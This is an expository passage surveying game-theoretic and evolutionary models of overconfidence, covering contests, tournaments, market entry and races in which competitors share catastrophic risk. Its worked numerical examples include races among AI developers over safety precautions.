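Neither player gains from overrating his own ability. A favourite whose effort counts double but who thinks it counts fourfold becomes complacent, spends 18.5 and nets 42.3 instead of 44.4. An underdog who overrates himself thinks the race is closer than it is and spends too much. Both would gain from underrating themselves somewhat. The favourite nets 45.6 if he believes he has no advantage, and the underdog nets 12.5 if he thinks his effort is half as effective as it is.

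Laboratory evidence partly supports Dixit. Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found that favourites who moved first spent more than they would have in the equilibrium without commitment, and that underdogs often chose the best reply to that move. Together, the players used up significantly more of the prize than they did without the first move. However, the experiment tested only commitment by moving first, not by false belief.

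### More than two players

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's results change when more players join. With several equal players, each has a low chance of winning, so a player who overrates himself no longer thinks he is comfortably ahead and instead thinks more effort would bring the prize within reach.

When three equal players compete for a prize of 100 and all are realists, each spends 22.2 and nets 11.1. If one of them thinks his effort counts double, he spends 24.9 and the two realists cut back to 21.7. He wins 36 per cent of the time and nets 11.6, against 10.1 for each rival. The same belief slightly hurt him against one opponent, but here he nets more than his rivals and more than he would as a realist. This fits Dixit's finding that, with many players, any one of them gains by committing to extra effort as long as no rival has more than an even chance of winning. But if all three think their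 own effort counts double, each spends 25 and nets only 8.3.

When n equal players compete for a prize of 100 and each believes his own effort is λ times as effective as it is, each spends 100λ(n − 1)/(λ + n − 1)². Spending rises with λ until λ equals n − 1, then falls, so with two players any overconfidence reduces spending. Five realists spend 16 each, or 80 in total. If each overrates his own effort by 53 per cent, together they spend the whole prize. If each thinks his effort is four times as effective as it is, they spend 25 each, or 125 in total. Each then expects to win half the time and gain 25 on average, but actually wins a fifth of the time and loses 5 on average. With 20 players, total spending equals the prize when each overrates his effort by only 6 per cent.

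Realists may then stay out. When the others already spend more than 100, the first unit a realist spends adds less than one unit to his expected winnings. Five players who each think their effort counts four times as much as it does drive him out, but five who think it counts eleven times as much do not, because they are so sure of winning that they spend less. Overrating the prize can have the same effect. Under the general equilibrium formula in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), two players who think the prize is worth 200 spend 50 each, and a third who sees that it is worth 100 spends nothing. The two who stay in only break even on average.

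Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also prove that overconfidence always draws more players into a contest, which is relevant to the excess entry seen in laboratory markets. But overconfident players don't necessarily win. If less able players believe they are as able as at least two abler players who judge themselves realistically, they try harder than they would with accurate beliefs. They still try less hard than the abler players, however, and are always less likely to win.

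Participants in laboratory contests regularly spend more than the equilibrium amount. According to Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, overconfidence can explain this only when there are more than two players. A player who acts as if the prize were bigger than it is, perhaps because he enjoys winning, would overspend with any number of players. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris propose an experiment that varies both confidence and the number of players to help separate the two explanations.

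### Rank-order tournaments

The rank-order tournament, which the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced in 1981, is a common model of promotion. Each worker's output depends on ability, effort and luck, and the worker with the highest output wins. The result depends on the gap between two workers' outputs rather than each one's share of the total.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, find that a player who is moderately more confident than his rival works harder and is more likely to win, provided that the rival is not too overconfident himself. If he is much more confident, he works less hard than the rival and is more likely to lose. Suppose the prize is 100, effort costs half its square, and luck follows a logistic distribution and matters enough that two realists each exert an effort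 of 5. A player who overrates the effect of his effort by a fifth exerts 5.8 and wins 54 per cent of the time. If he overrates it fivefold, he exerts 4.1 and wins 46 per cent of the time. In both cases his true payoff falls slightly, because here too an equal rival hardly reacts.

If both players overrate their effort by a fifth in this tournament, each exerts 5.9 instead of 5. In a Tullock contest between equals, any such shared bias leads both players to spend less than two realists would. An employer who wants hard work might therefore welcome overconfident staff in a tournament but not in a two-person Tullock contest.

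Overconfidence can raise or lower a worker's effort, depending on how he thinks confidence and effort combine. In *Are Overconfident Players More Likely to Win Tournaments and Contests?* (2021), Santos-Pinto finds that an overconfident player is more likely than his rival to win a tournament when the two are complements, because believing in his talent makes an extra hour seem more productive, but less likely when they are substitutes, because his talent seems to make the extra hour unnecessary. In *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted* (2022), Santos-Pinto finds that, when they are complements, a little overconfidence improves a worker's chance of promotion and too much reduces it, while an underconfident worker always has a smaller chance than an unbiased rival.

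Overprecision affects contests through risk-taking instead of effort. *Confidence Heterogeneity* and other papers in this literature mostly leave it aside, but Goel and Thakor (2008) model managers who underestimate risk while competing over two rounds to become chief executive. According to the summary in *Learning and overconfidence in elimination contests* (2025), such managers take more risks, which raises their chances of promotion. When only the best result counts, a bold manager's failures hurt his chances no more than a cautious manager's mediocre results.

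### Patent races and the timing of entry

A patent race can be equivalent to a Tullock contest. If each firm's chance of making the discovery in any given week is proportional to what it has invested, its chance of being first equals its share of total investment. Baye and Hoppe (2003) set out when patent races and innovation tournaments are strategically equivalent to Tullock contests. The earlier results apply to those that are, provided a losing firm loses only its own investment. A race whose accidents harm every competitor needs another model. A firm that overestimates the patent's value will outspend an equal rival and win more often, but net less than it would with accurate beliefs. A firm that overestimates its scientists will invest slightly too little if it has one equal rival, and may gain from its overconfidence if it has several.

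These models leave out timing. *The Impact of Optimism on the Order and Timing of Entry* (Whalley and Zhang, 2019) studies two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to enter a new market, where demand fluctuates randomly around a trend. Each firm wants to wait until demand is high, but also wants to enter before its rival, because the first to enter earns monopoly profits until the other joins.

Suppose entry costs 100. A firm's annual earnings are twice the level of demand while it is alone in the market and equal to the level of demand once both firms are in. The interest rate is 5 per cent, true growth is 2 per cent a year, and volatility is 30 per cent. If both owners are realists, each is willing to enter first once demand reaches 3.40, and one of them does. The leader would have preferred to wait until demand reached 5.58, but the other firm would have entered first. At 3.40, leading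 and following are both worth 53.6, because competition to enter first has eliminated the advantage of leading.

Now suppose one owner believes that growth will be 4 per cent. If he came second, he would enter when demand reached 10.0, whereas a realist would wait until 11.2. A realist who went first would therefore have a shorter monopoly, so he isn't willing to do so until demand reaches 3.62. The optimist can wait until just before that point and still enter first. Optimism normally makes an investor move sooner, but Whalley and Zhang prove that here the more optimistic he is, the later he enters, as long as the threat from his rival is what makes him hurry.

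Whalley and Zhang value each firm according to its owner's beliefs. At the true growth rate, when demand is 3.40, the optimist's position is worth 56.6 and the realist's is still 53.6. The optimist gains because his mistake would cost him money only if he came second and entered too soon, which never happens. Like the optimist in the duopoly, he benefits only if his rival knows what he believes.

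Optimism can leave both firms worse off when it leads the weaker one to enter first. Suppose that the realist's revenues are 10 per cent higher than the optimist's, both alone and in competition. If both owners had accurate beliefs, the stronger firm would enter first, at 3.59. If the optimist expects growth of 4 per cent, the weaker firm enters first, at 3.12. Its true value is then 40.4, compared with 47.5 if it had let the stronger firm lead. The stronger firm's position is worth 54.1 instead of 63.0. Whalley and Zhang find that optimism is most likely to reverse the order of entry when volatility is low and when competition would destroy much of the monopoly profit.

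An optimist with no serious rival enters too early but loses very little by it. In the example, he would enter at 5.0 instead of 5.58 and lose about 0.3 per cent of the project's value. Whalley and Zhang treat optimism as a fixed trait and cite evidence that people absorb bad news less readily than good. The realist would have no reason to hold back if he expected the optimist to notice that growth was only 2 per cent.

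## Models of races in which every competitor bears the risk

In a race to build a dangerous technology, the winner's accident may also harm the losers, so staying out doesn't protect a company.

Suppose two companies are in such a race. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe leaves both with −100, whoever causes it. Two careful companies are equally likely to win and never cause a catastrophe, so each expects 50. A fast company beats a careful one 75 per cent of the time, but a fast winner has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected payoff from winning fast is 80 − 20 = 60, so a fast company facing a careful one expects 0.75 × 60 = 45. The careful one expects 10, because it gains 25 from its own wins and loses 15 from its rival's catastrophes. Two fast companies expect 20 each.

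| Company A | Company B | Chance of catastrophe | True payoffs (A, B) | What A expects if it puts the risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | 50, 50 | 50 |
| fast | careful | 15% | 45, 10 | 67.5 |
| careful | fast | 15% | 10, 45 | 21.25 |
| fast | fast | 20% | 20, 20 | 42.5 |

An accurate company stays careful against a careful rival, because it expects 50 from staying careful and 45 from going fast. A company that puts the risk at 5 per cent goes fast, because it expects 67.5 from doing so. Its accurate rival then goes fast too, because that brings 20 and staying careful brings 10. Both companies end up with 20 instead of 50, although only one of them misjudged the risk.

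At most, the optimist gains relative to its rival. If the rival can't speed up in time, the optimist gets 45 and the rival gets 10, but the optimist would have got 50 by being careful. If the rival does speed up, the optimist has no lead. The optimist's speed doesn't deter the rival, because the best reply to speed is more speed. In the duopoly, by contrast, a firm that expected its rival to produce more cut its own output.

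Slightly underestimating the risk is enough to start the race. If the risk is p, going fast against a careful rival yields 75(1 − 2p), which is more than 50 whenever p is below one sixth. A company that puts the risk at 16 per cent instead of 20 therefore goes fast. Its rival would stay careful only if the true risk were above one third, and the optimist's true payoff would then be less than 25. If the true risk were below one sixth, accurate companies would go fast too. So optimism doesn't raise the true payoff at any level of risk in this example.

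Pessimism can help both companies when it is known. Two companies that judge the risk accurately may both go fast, and get 20 each, if each fears that the other will. If one is known to put the risk at 40 per cent, its rival can count on it to stay careful, so the rival stays careful too and both get 50. But against an optimist who goes fast, the pessimist still stays careful and gets 10, when it could have got 20 by going fast.

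In the model of *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, a participant who ignores safety precautions risks a setback in which only that participant loses its gains. If a catastrophe in the example hurt only the company that caused it, a careful company facing a fast one would get 25 and would gain only 5 by speeding up, compared with 10 when both suffer.

### Cutting precautions to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets teams choose any level of safety from 0 to 1, whereas the companies above could only be careful or fast. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. When a rival succeeds,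 a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety), where n is the number of teams. With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, each chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the enmity e between two teams is 0.5, both choose full safety. Learning about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If each team in the first example learns its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds.

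Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team knows the true risk, but their model can be extended to cover misjudged risk. Suppose that neither of two teams knows its own capability, and that one of them thinks the probability of disaster at any safety level is three quarters of what it really is. If both teams judged the risk accurately, each would choose a safety level of 0.5 and get 0.25 on average, and the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent. In the new equilibrium, the optimist lowers its safety to 0.34 and its accurate rival lowers its own to 0.45. The optimist wins 60 per cent of the time and gets 0.20 on average, against 0.18 for its rival, and the chance of disaster rises to 62 per cent.

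If all capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, because with any more safety the second team would want to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. A further extension of the model is to suppose that the second team thinks the risk is half its true size. That team would then rather win with no precautions than lose to a careful leader, so the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the second team can't overtake it even with no precautions. The chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent, and the second team's true payoff halves. If only the leader underestimates the risk, nothing changes, because it still wants the highest safety level that lets it win.

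In the laboratory, too, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, so competition may lead to unsafe choices even when nobody underestimates the risk.

Overrating one's own capability has the opposite effect to underrating the risk. When two teams are at full enmity and each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 that believes it has 0.8 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. It takes more care and is less likely to win, like the complacent favourite in a Tullock contest.

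### When the shared loss cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* deals with the end of a race, when either of two players could deploy the technology and the first to do so takes the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 50, deployment costs 20, the technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each player 200. The player who deploys first gets 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 20 = −20. The other player gets no prize but still bears the risk, and so gets −0.2 × 200 = −40. Each player is therefore better off deploying than letting the rival do it.

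The expected loss from a disaster is 40 for both players, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. He wants to go first whenever 80 per cent of the prize exceeds the cost of 20, which is true for any prize above 25. But he expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is above 75. Between 25 and 75, which the paper calls the "suicide region", both players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a disaster cost 400, they would still rush for any prize above 25, but the suicide region would extend to 125.

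The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy a system that is just as dangerous. If both held back, they would have more time for safety research, which in this model makes the technology safer. The paper contrasts its result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who studied the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first.

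The formulas imply that misjudging how bad a disaster would be has no effect on when a player deploys, and that misjudging how likely it is has only a small effect. A player who puts the risk at 5 per cent for both sides is willing to deploy once the prize reaches 21 instead of 25. If he does, he gets −43 and his rival gets −40.

A player who thinks his system is safer than his rival's may deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. Suppose he believes his own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and his rival's has 80 per cent. He then thinks that going first reduces the expected loss from a disaster by 20, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The paper calls this benefit the "saviour premium". It grows with the harm from a disaster, so the worse he thinks a disaster would be, the more reason he has to race. Both players may believe they are the safer one, but at most one can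 be right. A player who is wrong has overestimated his rank in safety, a mistake known as overplacement, and his haste does nothing to reduce the danger.

The paper suggests slowing the race by making players pay if their systems prove unsafe or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. The formulas imply that optimism would weaken the first measure much more than the second. If the payment were 400, an accurate player would wait until the prize was worth 125, but a player who put the risk at 5 per cent would expect to pay much less and would deploy once it was worth 42. Guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent of the prize would also make an accurate player wait until 125, and the optimist would still wait until 105, because sharing the prize makes winning less valuable whatever he thinks of the risk. The paper also recommends a deposit that players forfeit if they deploy without a safety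 certificate, and that loss would not depend on their estimates of the risk either.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose C. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while a state that pauses has none.

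Suppose that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and uncertainty about the technology is at the lower of the two levels the paper plots. A racing state then beats a pausing one 82 per cent of the time. According to the paper's formulas, if C is below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to match the other's choice. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If W is 0.7, these limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9, which makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

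The paper treats C as an objective fact and leaves differing beliefs to future work, but its formulas can be adapted to show the effect of a false belief. Suppose that C is 3, so two states that correctly put the risk of racing at 15 per cent can both pause and get 0.5 each. If one of them instead puts the risk at 5 per cent, it will pause only if C is above 6.8, so it races. Its rival, which still puts the risk at 15 per cent, would get −0.19 by pausing and about −0.03 by racing, so it races too. A state that correctly put the risk at 15 per cent but believed C was 1 would start the same race. A 5 per cent estimate would not be unusual, since the paper notes that median forecasts for human extinction are often around that figure. It uses 15 per cent to include other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control.

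An optimistic state may also end up racing alone. Suppose C is 4 and one state would win 80 per cent of the time if both moved at the same speed. If both judged the risk accurately, both would pause. If the weaker state put the risk at 5 per cent, it would race, and the stronger one would still prefer to pause. The weaker state's chance of winning would rise from 20 to 53 per cent, but its true payoff would fall from 0.20 to 0.13. The stronger state's payoff would fall from 0.80 to 0.15.

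Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races alone gets 4, two that both hold back get 3 each, two that both race get 2 each, and one that holds back alone gets 0, so racing is better whatever the other state does. They lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. A state then gains nothing by racing against one that holds back. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. A state that still believed the first set of payoffs would race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this could convince its rival to race too, making the belief in an inevitable race self-fulfilling.

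### When firms can change speed at any time

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and the firms risk a disaster whenever the leader's capability is ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing forever is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. In the paper's worked example, the intermediate range runs from one sixth to one third.

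In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, where the risk is in the middle range, two firms that keep pace with safety each get 0.40 per unit of current profit, and two that race each get 0.345. Their paper doesn't cover false beliefs, but a firm that put the risk at less than half its true level would expect about 0.42 from racing, so it would race. Its rival would then have no reason to hold back, because only the leader's capability creates the risk, and both would get 0.345. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a time, since a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

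Racing can be very dangerous even when every competitor judges the risk correctly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each lab gains from arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the main scenario, the labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions borrowed from another scenario, and Gan adjusted the strength of competition in the model to match that speed. Under a common speed limit that served the labs' joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

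If one lab in Gan's model slows to the speed the common limit would set, its rivals slow only part of the way. Similarly, if optimism makes one lab speed up, its rivals might speed up somewhat too. Gan doesn't test this, and finds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize is divided.

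## Models of how overconfidence could evolve

In the models of firms and races, whether a false belief benefits its holder depends mostly on how rivals respond to it. In Johnson and Fowler's model, it can benefit its holder even though rivals never find out about it. As in the population that Heifetz and colleagues studied, nobody chooses to be overconfident, and the levels of confidence that bring in the most resources become more common over the generations.

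### Two individuals and one resource

When two individuals meet over a resource, each claims it if he thinks he is stronger. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins. If neither claims it, it goes to waste.

Besides misjudging each other's strength, individuals may add a fixed amount to their own, or subtract one, and selection acts on this bias.

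Suppose the resource is worth 20, each side loses 10 in a fight, and everyone is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a rival's strength by 10. A has a strength of 54 and B has 50. If neither is biased, A sees B as 40 or 60 and claims the resource half the time. B sees A as 44 or 64 and also claims it half the time. They fight in a quarter of their meetings, and in another quarter nobody takes the resource. On average A gets 7.5 and B gets 2.5.

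Now suppose A overrates himself by 10. He thinks his strength is 64, so he claims even when B's strength looks like 60. He gets 20 when B stays away and 10 when B fights, which averages 15, twice what he got before. B now loses 5 on average.

The same bias hurts A when he meets C, whose strength is 69. Without the bias, A would see C as 59 or 79 and never claim. With the bias, he claims whenever he sees C as 59. C always claims, so A loses 10 in half of their meetings, an average of 5 per meeting.

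A bias of 10 therefore gains 7.5 against rivals who are up to 10 points weaker, loses 5 against rivals who are 10 to 20 points stronger, and changes nothing against anyone else. If both groups of rivals are equally common, the bias is beneficial on average. In general, the gain is half the value of the resource minus a quarter of the cost of a fight, and the loss is half the cost of a fight. With errors of this kind, overconfidence spreads when the resource is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight.

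The calculation is the same if the rivals are overconfident too, so the bias keeps its advantage even after everyone has it. But it doesn't grow beyond 10, because somebody with a larger bias would claim more often against slightly stronger rivals, who always claim as well, and lose every extra fight. If the resource is worth between a third of the cost of a fight and 1.5 times that cost, accurate self-assessment is stable. If it is worth less than a third, underconfidence spreads. Van Veelen and Nowak (2011), commenting on the model in *Evolution*, explain the pattern with a simple rule, which is to fight if you think you are stronger. The rule works better with an inflated view of oneself when the prize is large, and with a modest view when the cost of a fight is high. They add that the model allows stable mixtures of overconfident and underconfident people.

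### Uncertainty and the cost of losing

Greater uncertainty about rivals favours a larger bias. If everyone could see everyone else's strength exactly, the best rule would be to claim when stronger and yield when weaker, and any bias would cause mistakes. Bias is useful because a rival who looks stronger may be weaker. The larger the errors in judging strength, the stronger a weaker rival can look, and the more bias it takes to make a claim against him. If the errors in the example were 20 instead of 10, the bias would settle at 20.

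Real errors vary in size. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so that most are smaller than 10 and a few are much larger. The bias then settles at 5 if the resource is worth twice the cost of a fight, and at 10 if it is worth five times the cost. Accurate self-assessment is stable only if the resource is worth exactly 0.8 times the cost, which fits Johnson and Fowler's conclusion that unbiased beliefs survive only under limited conditions. The threshold of 1.5 therefore depends on the shape of the error distribution, but bias increases with uncertainty in both versions, doubling when the errors double.

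A fight may also cost the loser more than the winner. In the version with errors of exactly 10, overconfidence then spreads if the resource is worth more than the loser's cost plus half the winner's cost. The loser's cost counts in full because the overconfident individual's extra claims against stronger rivals always lead to fights, which he loses, while the winner's cost counts for half because the weaker rivals he can beat fight back only half the time. If each side's cost is 10, the threshold is 15. If the loser's cost is 20 and the winner's is zero, the threshold rises to 20. For the same total cost, overconfidence is therefore less likely to evolve when the loser bears most of it than when both sides share it equally.

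### When individuals can bluff

Individuals in Johnson and Fowler's model may misjudge a rival, but the rival does nothing to mislead them. In Li and colleagues' model, rivals can exaggerate their ability. Each individual has a fixed real ability, an amount of overconfidence that he adds to it when he judges himself, and an amount of bluff that raises the ability others see.

Suppose somebody with an ability of 0.5 meets a rival with 0.6 who neither bluffs nor overrates himself. If he overrates himself by 0.2 and doesn't bluff, both claim the resource and he loses the fight. If he also bluffs by 0.3, the rival sees an ability of 0.8 and backs off. Bluffing helps at once, but overconfidence does so only if something else keeps the rival away. In the simulations, where individuals copied their more successful neighbours, those who bluffed little disappeared first. Only then did the more overconfident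 ones start to do better than the rest, and the population ended up with high levels of both bluffing and overconfidence.

Fights reveal people's real abilities, so Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a third party can punish those exposed by a fight. A punished offender's overconfidence and bluffing both drop to the lowest levels in the population. Punishment reduced both traits, especially when people were inclined to challenge each other and so fought more often, but eliminating bluffing took heavier punishment. Weaker individuals received most of the punishment. Abler ones rarely lost a fight, so they ended up more overconfident and bluffed more than average.

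In this model, unlike in Johnson and Fowler's, the value of the resource relative to the cost of fighting made little difference to overconfidence. This is probably because overconfidence here depends on rivals believing a bluff rather than on their chance errors.

### Simulated wars

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated wars among 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. When a state decides whether to attack, it multiplies its own resources by a fixed confidence factor, so a state with a factor of 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is. It sees its neighbours' resources accurately. In each round it attacks the neighbour it has the best chance of beating, if it estimates that chance at above one half. Actual resources determine the odds of winning, and the winner takes a province from the loser.

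Overconfident states took over, even though the only extra wars that overconfidence causes are against stronger states. In one typical run, the survivors overrated their resources about fourfold. Johnson and colleagues also tried 162 combinations of settings, such as the size of the grid and how much resources matter in battle. The median confidence factor at the end was always above 1, ranging from 1.05 to 3.09. States with moderate overconfidence did best.

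The first of the three reasons Johnson and colleagues give is a "lottery effect". Overconfident states fight more wars, and many of them perish, but a few win several in a row and become big enough to keep winning. Van Veelen and Nowak make a similar point about roulette. Suppose 1,000 cautious people keep £100 each, while 1,000 others who think they have a gift for the game start with £100 each and bet everything on red five times in a row. At a wheel with 18 red numbers out of 37, about 27 of the gamblers end up with £3,200 and the rest with nothing. The gamblers average only about £87, but the richest people are all gamblers. Where only the top few survive or reproduce, selection can therefore favour a belief that makes its average holder worse off.

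Overconfident states also tend to attack a weak neighbour at the same time as others do, without coordinating, and the neighbour has to divide its defences. The third reason is that the rest of the population is cautious. If states attack only when they have much better than even odds, overconfident ones fight wars that accurate ones would probably win but pass up. If states are willing to attack at worse than even odds, underconfident ones do better.

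The advantage shrinks when fighting also destroys resources on both sides, and it disappears if wars destroy enough. The states in the model also can't learn or form defensive alliances. Johnson and colleagues argue that learning would only speed up the spread of overconfidence, but accept that defensive alliances could protect weak states. They don't claim that overconfidence is still an advantage, and they say that since 1945, states that started wars have lost most of them.

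### Bold action without a false belief

In all of these models, individuals gain resources by deciding to claim or attack, and one who judged himself accurately could make the same decision as an overconfident one. Suppose that A, whose strength is 54, knows his own strength and also knows that he misjudges rivals by 10. If he meets a rival who looks like 59, the rival's real strength is either 49 or 69, with equal probability. By claiming, A would gain an average of 15 against the weaker rival and lose 10 against the stronger one, so claiming is worth 2.5 on average. He therefore claims, although his rival looks stronger. If he does the same calculation for every possible rival, he claims against anyone who looks weaker than 64, just as he would if he wrongly believed that his strength was 64.

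Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, distinguish a cognitive bias, which is a distorted belief, from an outcome bias, which is behaviour that does worse than it could. They think explanations based on overestimating one's chances in conflicts still fall short in crucial ways. Selection eliminates behaviour that does worse, but several beliefs can produce the behaviour that remains. So a model in which bold individuals win doesn't by itself explain why anyone would hold a false belief.

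Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett (2009) point out that a person can avoid a harmful mistake by adopting a "cautious-action policy", without changing what he believes. For example, he can always look before crossing a street even if he doesn't think a car is coming. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) apply this to error management theory, which holds that evolution favours biases towards the less harmful of two mistakes. They argue that the theory adds something new only if people's capacity to form accurate beliefs is limited. Otherwise it reduces to the standard theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability.

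*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013), published in the same journal issue as Marshall and colleagues' paper, replies that such limits are severe. People can't keep accurate statistics on how likely or how harmful their mistakes are, and even if they could, the calculation would be slow and prone to error. A biased belief may have taken fewer resources to evolve, been quicker to use, or been easier to build from existing mental machinery. Evolution also can't reach a better design if every intermediate step makes the animal worse off.

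The simulated wars' designers similarly argue that overconfidence is a better source of boldness than pure aggression, because overconfident states still avoid wars they expect to lose. They also consider it simpler than a deliberate taste for risk, which requires good information about the odds.

These replies explain why a shortcut might evolve, but not why it should be a false belief. Somebody who claimed unless his rival looked more than 10 points stronger would need no more time or information than an overconfident person, and wouldn't have to deceive himself. A false belief has a clearer advantage if it does something that boldness can't, as in von Hippel and Trivers's proposal that believing in oneself helps to persuade others. Van Veelen and Nowak leave open whether people combine a simple rule with an inflated self-image or weigh the odds correctly.

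The two explanations make different predictions when the stakes change. If the cost of a fight doubles to 20, claiming against a rival who looks like 59 would lose A 5 on average. An accurate A realises this and stops, while an overconfident A still thinks he is stronger and carries on. So we learn little about someone's beliefs from seeing him take bold risks when the prize is large. We would learn more if he took the same risks after the costs had risen, or if he overrated himself when he had nothing to gain by it. Marshall and colleagues warn that such evidence is hard to collect, because people experience cognitive biases subjectively.

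Anneli Jefferson criticises the error management account of optimism, arguing that it is difficult to match to the existing data and that some of the evidence contradicts it.

Error management theory doesn't always predict optimism. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues compare cautious animals to smoke alarms, which manufacturers make sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast because missing a real fire would be much worse. They cite a model in which animals that overestimate the risk from predators die less often than those that judge it accurately. The logic that favours overrating one's own strength also favours exaggerating a danger when overlooking it could be fatal.

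### What overconfidence costs the population

As in the duopoly, a bias can spread even if it leaves everybody worse off. Take the example with a resource worth 20, and pairs whose strengths differ by less than 20. If everyone is accurate, an eighth of meetings lead to a fight, and in another eighth nobody takes the resource. If everyone has the bias of 10, half of meetings lead to a fight and someone always takes the resource. The bias lowers a pair's average combined payoff from 15 to 10.

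| Value of the resource (a fight costs each side 10) | Bias that selection favours | Combined payoff if all are accurate | Combined payoff with the favoured bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 32.5 | 30 |
| 60 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 10 | 67.5 | 70 |

Overconfidence spreads once the resource is worth more than 15, but the population benefits only when it is worth more than 60. Between those values, the losses from extra fights exceed the value of the resources that would otherwise go to waste. The gain above 60 also depends on some resources otherwise going to waste. In the simulated wars, every province already belongs to a state, so conquest only transfers territory, and any damage from the fighting is a pure loss.

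The loss can be larger when the person who decides to fight doesn't bear the full cost. Johnson and colleagues point out that in real wars, political leaders often share in the spoils without suffering much of the damage. Suppose that the resource is worth 10 and a fight costs each side 10. Individuals who fought and bore the whole cost would remain accurate. But for a leader who receives the whole resource and bears only half the cost, the ratio of value to cost is 2, so overconfidence benefits him. If both sides have such leaders, their combined payoff falls from 6.25 to zero.

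These models also assume that someone who gives up a claim is safe, whereas a competitor who drops out of a shared-risk race is still exposed to the risk. A disaster that harmed the bold and the cautious equally would not stop overconfidence from spreading, because it would leave their relative payoffs unchanged.

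## Experiments on market entry and trading

In a laboratory, researchers know what every possible decision would have earned, so they can check whether people who overrate themselves gain or lose by it. Many of these experiments study excess entry, in which more firms enter a market than it can profitably support. Many new businesses fail soon after they open. Their founders may have overrated themselves, but they may also have known that the odds were poor and thought the possible profit worth the risk, or planned to make some quick money and leave. A list of failed firms doesn't show which explanation is correct.

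Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, designed a game to test the last explanation. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019), which repeated the experiment, describes the rules. In each game, 12 to 16 people decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for two, four, six or eight successful firms. Anyone who stays out keeps $10. If there is room for four, the four highest-ranked entrants gain $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every other entrant loses $10. The successful entrants gain $50 in total whatever the capacity, so entrants as a group break even when their number exceeds the capacity by five, and lose money when it exceeds it by more.

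The players play 12 rounds in which their ranks are random and 12 in which their ranks depend on how well they do at puzzles or a trivia quiz about sport and current events. They learn their ranks only after making all their decisions. Because the same people play both sets of rounds, a taste for gambling should affect both equally.

Entrants together made an average of $16.87 per round when ranks were random, but lost $1.56 when ranks depended on skill. The difference means that almost two more people entered each round when ranks were based on skill.

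### Reference-group neglect

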